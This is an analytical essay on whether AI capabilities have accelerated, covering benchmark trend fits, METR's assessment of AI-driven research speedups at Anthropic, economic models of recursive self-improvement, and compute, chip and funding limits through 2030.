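Among models without reasoning training, the record score rose by 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the record score has risen by 14 points a year.

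The first two rows are relevant to the forecasts of early 2023. For 50 weeks after GPT-4's release, no published model clearly beat it. Claude 3 Opus then scored a third of a point higher, though the uncertainty in each score is several points. METR's figures of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes for the two versions of GPT-4 are consistent with this lack of clear progress.

Brockman's prediction that 2023 would make 2022 look sleepy was therefore right about one release and wrong about the rest of the year. GPT-4 scored 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, about two years' progress at the old rate, but his own company already had that model. Clark's "compounding exponential" was less accurate at first. Published progress stalled for a year after his thread, and the clear speed-up came about 19 months after it. Meanwhile, other companies were catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude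 2, from July 2023, scored 119.5, and within eight months Anthropic had drawn level with OpenAI.

One could still suspect that the ECI understates progress between 126 and 133, where the record stood during those slow months. Lewis (2026) makes a broader form of this objection in *General capability*. He argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each point represents an equal improvement, so words such as "exponential" describe the measure but perhaps not the ability itself.

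Companies behind the frontier provide a partial check, because a squeezed scale should have slowed their scores over the same range. The record score took 18 months to rise from 126.2 to 132.7, but the Chinese company DeepSeek went from 124.6 to 133.1 in under eight months in 2024, without a reasoning model. Followers can copy existing methods, which alone might explain the faster rise. Even so, a flaw in the scale does not seem to explain the slow year. Lewis's objection holds against any claim about capability in general, but it is weaker against the narrower finding that two measures, built in different ways, both show slow growth in 2023 and faster growth from the second half of 2024.

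### Epoch's test of eight curves

A steeper line after a date chosen in hindsight is weak evidence of acceleration, because people can find a break in almost any noisy series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) addressed this problem by testing which kind of curve best predicted the capabilities of models not used to fit it.

The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The last column describes what each curve would mean for METR's time horizon.

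| Curve | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | differs between the two groups |
| Line with a possible break | one line, or a line that bends once | may change once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | shortens very slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | shortens steadily |
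| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | shortens |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | shortens ever more sharply |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | reaches zero at a definite date |

Epoch tested each curve on METR's data by fitting it to models released up to January 2024 and measuring its error on later ones. It then added the next model and fitted the curve again, repeating this to the end of the series. The main score was the average error over the following six months. The broad conclusions were the same across four ways of preparing the data, such as using only models that set a record, or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch also left out single models or short stretches of data to see whether the ranking of the curves would change.

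On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, accelerating curves predicted progress clearly better than a single line. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models worked best overall. Reasoning models started with a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate of growth.

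WeirdML was the exception, since a single line fitted its results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code for each problem and have no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Later ECI data on published models fit one lasting change of pace better than continuing acceleration. The record score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If the rate were still rising, as Clark seems to have meant, the second figure should be clearly higher.

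### One jump, or a lasting change

The ECI record kept rising faster than before even after the jump that came with reasoning models. Reasoning training was a new technique, and new techniques often bring quick gains that soon run out, so growth could have slowed again. The two ECI trend lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, about nine months' progress at the old rate. If growth had then returned to that rate, about 6 points a year, the record would have been around 148 in June 2026, but it was 162.5.

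A more careful version of the objection allows for some years of rapid growth before the gains shrink. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve directly to the horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which each gain is smaller than the one before, fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

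That comparison favors the S-curve. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues measured error on the horizon itself, where a 10% miss on the longest horizon in their data, 173 minutes, adds ten times as much error as predicting twice the true value for GPT-4. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

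Results from newer models have since ruled out the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. If that point was in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes on the task set Ge and colleagues used, the ceiling would be a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, reached almost five hours on the same tasks. Even the low end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is five hours.

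Their main model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the underlying language model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. Both b and r follow S-curves over time. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several such curves, each starting later than the last, can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting. The growth rate falls as the older curves level off, and growth stops once the last one has passed its inflection point.

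In the fitted model, the inflection point for language models is November 2024 and the one for reasoning is June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. Epoch's study cannot rule out such a flattening, because none of its eight curves can level off. METR tried S-curves but rejected them on the grounds that progress had not yet slowed and that early data are a poor guide to the ceiling. The limits of early data are a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but not to assume that there isn't one.

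The forecast has had about five months to come true, and there is little sign of it so far. No published model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, 12 weeks after its release, but an earlier record stood for nearly 15 weeks and no slowdown followed. Its score was also still within the range that Epoch's trend implied for the next record at that date. METR's November tests found continued exponential growth on some tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These results are consistent with Ge and colleagues' more general point that exponential growth would need further breakthroughs once the gains from reasoning are used up.

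### Work that is easy to grade

The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics. A computer can check whether a program runs or an answer is correct, which makes it easier to test models on these tasks and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success, so it works best where success is easy to recognise. Companies have therefore improved models most in the areas that researchers find easiest to measure. Epoch warned that its result may not apply to other work.

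WeirdML complicates this explanation because a computer grades it too, so automatic grading evidently doesn't guarantee acceleration. It may also matter whether companies have trained their models for the kind of task being tested.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary jobs. The tasks require no cooperation, few involve a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Witkin also says METR's human completion times come from a small and biased group of people. This last problem affects the level of the horizon more than its growth, since the doubling time would change only if the bias were greater for long tasks than for short ones.

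METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons for activities outside software, including driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found exponential growth in these too, though the horizons differed widely in length and the data for many activities were less detailed. This is evidence against the claim that only programming is improving, but it does not show that other areas have sped up since 2024. Showing that would take a longer series of good measurements than anyone has.

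Recent results are much weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the failures. Because these results come from a single date, they show that ability on these tasks is low but cannot yet show how fast it is improving.

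Data from real work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company figures with METR-style horizons that forecasters had estimated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the estimates predicted. This record covers only four months at one company, but it is the most direct evidence so far that tests can overstate how much AI progress is accelerating at work.

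### Unreleased models

All these trends use models' release dates, but companies often have better models that they have not released. If the delay before release were constant, say six months, the published curve would have the right shape but be six months late. A growing delay would hide some acceleration, and a shrinking one would make steady progress look like acceleration. The flat year after GPT-4 may therefore reflect when companies chose to release models as well as how quickly they were improving them.

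In the only substantial outside review so far, METR examined Anthropic's internal test scores, including those of three unreleased models better than any the public had seen. It estimated that since October 2025 the company had been improving its AI about twice as fast as before. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

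So progress may have accelerated a second time at one company, even though published models have followed a straight line since late 2024. However, METR's estimate, like the public data, covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

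## AI that helps to build better AI

AI companies use their own models to do research on the next ones. Clark had this in mind in 2022 and 2023, and it could explain why Anthropic has recently been improving its models about twice as fast as before. If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, each doubling of capability might take less time than the last. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

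### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a standard equation for research, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs only half as much training compute to reach the same capability. With a constant δ to set the units, A rises at the rate

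dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is research effort, meaning the people and computers at work on the problem. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for teams that duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is larger the faster ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

If R stays the same, growth slows as A rises, because researchers find the easy ideas first. For example, they can remove duplicated text from the training data only once. AI progress has kept up its pace partly because companies have added more people and chips, both of which have grown two- to threefold a year or a little more.

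Suppose that better AI adds to research effort, so that R is proportional to A^k. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λk − β), so it rises with A if λk is greater than β and falls if λk is smaller. The ratio λk/β therefore measures the loop's strength, and at a strength of 1 the growth rate stays constant. The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if staff and chips stay fixed, λ and β are both 1, and the first doubling takes a year.

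| Research effort after each doubling of A | Strength of the loop | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as much | 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 2 times as much | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.8 times as much | 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the bottom row, A would become infinite after 41 months, so something else would have to interrupt the growth first, as happened with von Foerster's population curve. Cunningham and colleagues call such growth a self-sustaining acceleration because it needs no extra staff or chips.

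A weaker loop still speeds up progress if staff and chips grow at a steady rate. In the equation, the growth rate settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without the loop, where s is the loop's strength. A loop of strength 0.5 would eventually double the pace of progress, which would then stay constant. So a company could improve its models twice as fast because of AI and still be far from runaway growth.

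### The work that stays slow

The strength of the loop depends on how much AI speeds up research as a whole, which can be much less than the speedup on the parts it is good at. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. That part now takes eight days, but the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and is 3.6 times faster overall. The work that AI didn't speed up now takes 71% of the time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the overall speedup is limited to fivefold.

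Deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run both slow AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product. If chips for experiments are scarce, setting up experiments ten times faster may mostly increase the number waiting to run.

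The improvements themselves are also limited. AI might become very good at tuning the low-level code that runs on chips, because a computer can quickly check whether a new version is faster. But code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of whatever AI cannot yet improve.

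The 80% calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Trying more ideas can partly make up for choosing them less well. But the skipped experiments were presumably less promising, so ten times as many experiments should produce fewer than ten times as many discoveries.

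### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is actually speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on training compute, headcount, code, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic turned down a small number of data requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's AI.

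METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models contributed to this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the technical report on an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, because it includes newer models.

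The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks put the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

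METR's broader judgement puts AI progress in October 2026 at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This judgement also draws on evidence METR could not publish, and most of the team agreed with it. Before the assessment, METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on more compute. thezvi was surprised that METR had not expected one. METR's change of mind adds some weight to its conclusion.

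METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. If that's right, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the total did. For example, if compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and continued at the same pace, progress from the other sources would have had to triple for the total to double.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace of improvement has doubled, this means it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. The evidence for a strong feedback loop therefore comes mainly from the last few months of data.

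For now, AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. METR heard that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this could change soon. METR saw no shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

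METR may be overestimating the acceleration because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may instead be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

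Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious if research feedback is dangerous, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

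The redactions matter because small differences can have practical consequences. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the uncertainty ranges from 1.3 to 3, nobody can reliably say whether a company is above or below 2.

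### How much of the research AI can do

AI companies now rely heavily on their own models. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in the six months to July. OpenAI presumably finds these models useful, but heavy use doesn't show how much research they yield.

Thezvi reports that the writer Benjamin Todd projected from Anthropic's internal data on AI research that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than what Claude already does. Clark's forecast is slower, giving a 60% chance, as of May 2026, that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

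Until then, the work that AI has not taken over limits how much partial automation can speed up research. If AI took over a quarter of the work and did it instantly, while the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.33 times faster. A twofold speed-up would then have to come largely from AI helping with work that people still lead, which fits what METR heard in its interviews.

Tests of how well AI does research on its own have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite the technical reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who examined four attempts at autonomous AI research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

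Optimisation suits AI because every attempt gets a score, so a model can try many small changes and keep whatever works. But benchmark questions differ from the problems of training a real language model, so good results may not carry over. If people still have to track down the difficult faults, debugging will stay slow.

There is also some evidence that models are getting better at research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But making a good decision within a project is probably easier than inventing a new method.

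### Why people misjudge their own speed

Anthropic employees report much larger gains than METR's twofold figure. In informal Slack polls, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

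In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. It randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

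The slowdown finding is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on code they already knew very well, where an assistant helps least. The gap between perceived and measured speed is more likely to have lasted, since better models do not make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Among developers who had returned from the original trial, AI cut task completion time by an estimated 18%, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits, the estimate was 4%. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers now refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI helps most were likely to be missing.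 This kind of trial gets less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because it is harder to find people willing to work without it.

Surveys are easier to run, but their answers vary widely. In a May 2026 METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, respondents estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times in April. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated a speed-up of only about 1.6 times for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

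Some of this disagreement comes from how people interpret the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold gain as one where the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. Employees answering a quick poll may instead be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, or of work that nobody would have bothered to do without it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

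Even if the twelvefold gain for individuals is accurate, it could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole gets done about twice as fast.

Counting code avoids relying on people's memories, but more code may not mean more useful work. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under several standard economic models, this increase implies that researchers' total output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that the code is no wordier than before and that each line is worth as much. Other METR staff disagree with the conclusion.

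### Two estimates of the loop's strength

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. In the September paper, Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably not strong enough yet. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, puts the chance at about even.

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three steps: more research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, better efficiency raises capability, and higher capability adds to research effort. They multiply the strengths of the three steps, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

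One estimate is that efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year. A doubling of research effort therefore goes with a doubling of efficiency, which gives the first step of the loop, from effort to efficiency, a strength of 1. Judging by past models, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, or about 15% more effort for each point.

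To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April were real and came entirely over those 16 points, each point would have added 9%. That gives the loop a strength of a little under 0.6. The true value should be lower, since the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated and labour is only part of research effort.

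To reach a strength of 1 over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort by about 12. Staff gave the same figure in October's Slack polls, but for a stronger model, which would need a larger multiple. The polls also measured how productive people felt, not how much research the company did. Still, an average over 16 points hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more than it used to, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

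Their conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain number. The estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A newer estimate that they also list covers all stages of training and puts the gain at tenfold a year. Changing only that figure would raise the strength of the loop from 0.6 to about 1.2 and reverse their conclusion. Even with the tenfold figure, the strength would be 0.6 again if AI had made research twice as productive instead of four times.

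Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating capability as a single quantity. In a model with only one kind of research labour, enough first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. Both have to improve quickly. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If it can do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

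Each part has its own return, which must be above 1:

- efficiency return = λη/β
- capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When AI technology improves by 1%, work per chip rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ%. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one kind of research work can make up for less of another. Tadepalli estimates μ from METR's time horizons and data on how long research tasks take, and uses earlier studies for the rate of efficiency gains.

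| | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain quantities many times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the weaker part in 80% of them.

The high capability return partly reflects an optimistic assumption about bottlenecks. Tadepalli sets σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, at 0.61. If AI could do 80% of tasks and had unlimited computing power, research capacity in the model could rise 62-fold, because people could concentrate on the remaining fifth and abundant AI work could partly substitute for theirs. If σ were 0, no substitution would be possible and the limit would be fivefold, as in the 100-day project. Even then, the capability return would be about 1.35, still above 1, if the other quantities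 stayed the same.

More seriously, Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and omits the compute that companies need for experiments and for training new models. If experiments are the bottleneck, 49% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a related risk, that some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then discover these algorithms but be unable to use them.

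The two papers reach different conclusions, but their results are compatible. Both put the return on research at about 1 because they compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly research effort responds to better AI today, and find the response too weak. Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run, when AI does nearly all tasks and research effort rises fully in step with it. The loop could be too weak now but become strong enough later.

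The feedback loop could also be strong enough to sustain acceleration in only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think such acceleration is more likely to start in narrow skills that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, than in everything people want from AI. The loop needs only the skills that help AI research, and those could keep improving rapidly while others lag behind.

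Both estimates would be much more certain if researchers knew how fast frontier algorithms are improving. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24%. Anthropic showed METR its internal estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are among the evidence it redacted.

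## Whether the pace can last until 2030

AI companies have improved their models by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that use it more efficiently. Growth in computing power will probably slow before 2030, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending and their share of the world's chips. It is much harder to predict whether better methods will make up for the slowdown, and forecasters have mostly underestimated them so far.

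### Compute multiplied by efficiency

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the plausible range at four- to sixfold. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scale much like the ECI and estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold a year.

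Researchers multiply the amount of computation used in training by the efficiency of the training methods to get what they call effective compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations. A year later it trains another with 5 × 10^25 operations and methods that are six times as efficient. The old methods would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations to produce an equally capable model, so effective compute has grown 30-fold.

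Because the two factors multiply, we can use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth. Better methods account for ln 6/ln 30, or 53%. Their share would be 41% if efficiency only tripled each year, as in the older estimate for pretraining, and 59% if it grew tenfold.

All these estimates depend on which models one compares. If a company is first to reach a new level of performance by spending heavily on inefficient methods, and a rival matches it for much less money a few months later, efficiency will appear to have jumped even though the best known method may have barely changed.

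Companies rarely reveal how much compute they use. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

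Some of Kaplan's evidence concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 did but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the gain evidently came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

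Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures also cover only one company, which believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

### Chip supply grows more slowly than training runs

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 chip met the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth in chip supply therefore slowed while progress in AI capabilities sped up.

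Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could handle 4.6 times as much agent work as those sold by mid-2025, with only 2.6 times the raw computing power. An agent keeps a long record of its task in memory, so its speed depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips improved both memory and links. A Russian account of the study, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that growth should slow because moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 multiplied a chip's estimated capacity by eight, whereas the next step should multiply it by about 2.2. These figures are estimates of potential capacity, and in a test with a real model, the GB300 achieved about half of its predicted output.

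Training compute has grown fivefold a year while chip sales have grown only 2.5-fold, partly because companies have let their training runs go on for longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's estimate that, for frontier models since 2018, clusters have had 1.7 times as many chips each year, runs have lasted 1.5 times as long and chips have been 1.4 times as fast. If runs kept lengthening at that rate, a three-month run would become a 15-month run after four years, and its methods would be out of date before it finished. If runs stopped getting longer, the other two factors would give growth of only 2.4-fold a year.

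The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of all AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI's computing power was then growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's was probably growing faster. If the three companies together had 25% in 2025, and their computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need 40% of the world's AI compute in 2026, 64% in 2027 and slightly more than all of it in 2028. Their growth therefore has to fall towards the world's rate within about two years.

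### What could run short

Chips are the tightest limit today, but money will probably be the first to force slower growth.

AI draws tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine large nuclear reactors. The paper found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. Construction has since been faster than that trend, and Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

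The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power. Computing power per unit of energy improves by only about a third each year, so if a single site's computing power kept doubling every seven months, it would need roughly 40 gigawatts after four more years. Nobody is likely to supply that much in one place. But companies can spread training over several sites and build their own power plants, so a shortage of electricity would delay them more than stop them. Local opposition may become as serious an obstacle as electricity, since many candidates in the American elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centres.

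**Chips.** Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Supply can jump when another manufacturer expands. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. But AI use seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to run it, which forces companies to choose between serving customers and training new models.

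**Money.** Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, this spending equaled 2.3% of American GDP, though not all of it was on AI or in the United States. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) finds no 20th-century precedent for investment on this scale. All of these companies except Microsoft now spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in, so they depend on outside capital.

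The computing power that a dollar buys rises by about 49% a year, so for the computing power of chips sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year. After four years, spending would be eight times as high, or about 18% of today's American GDP, roughly equal to all private investment in the country now. Analysts expect these companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, but they were already spending at a yearly rate of $920 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Unless the total goes far beyond $1 trillion, spending growth will slow next year.

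The best argument that the pace can last is that AI might pay for itself. Understanding AI points out that AI revenue has grown even faster than investment, and lenders will presumably keep lending as long as that continues. But revenue would have to keep multiplying for several more years, and investors can change their minds within a quarter.

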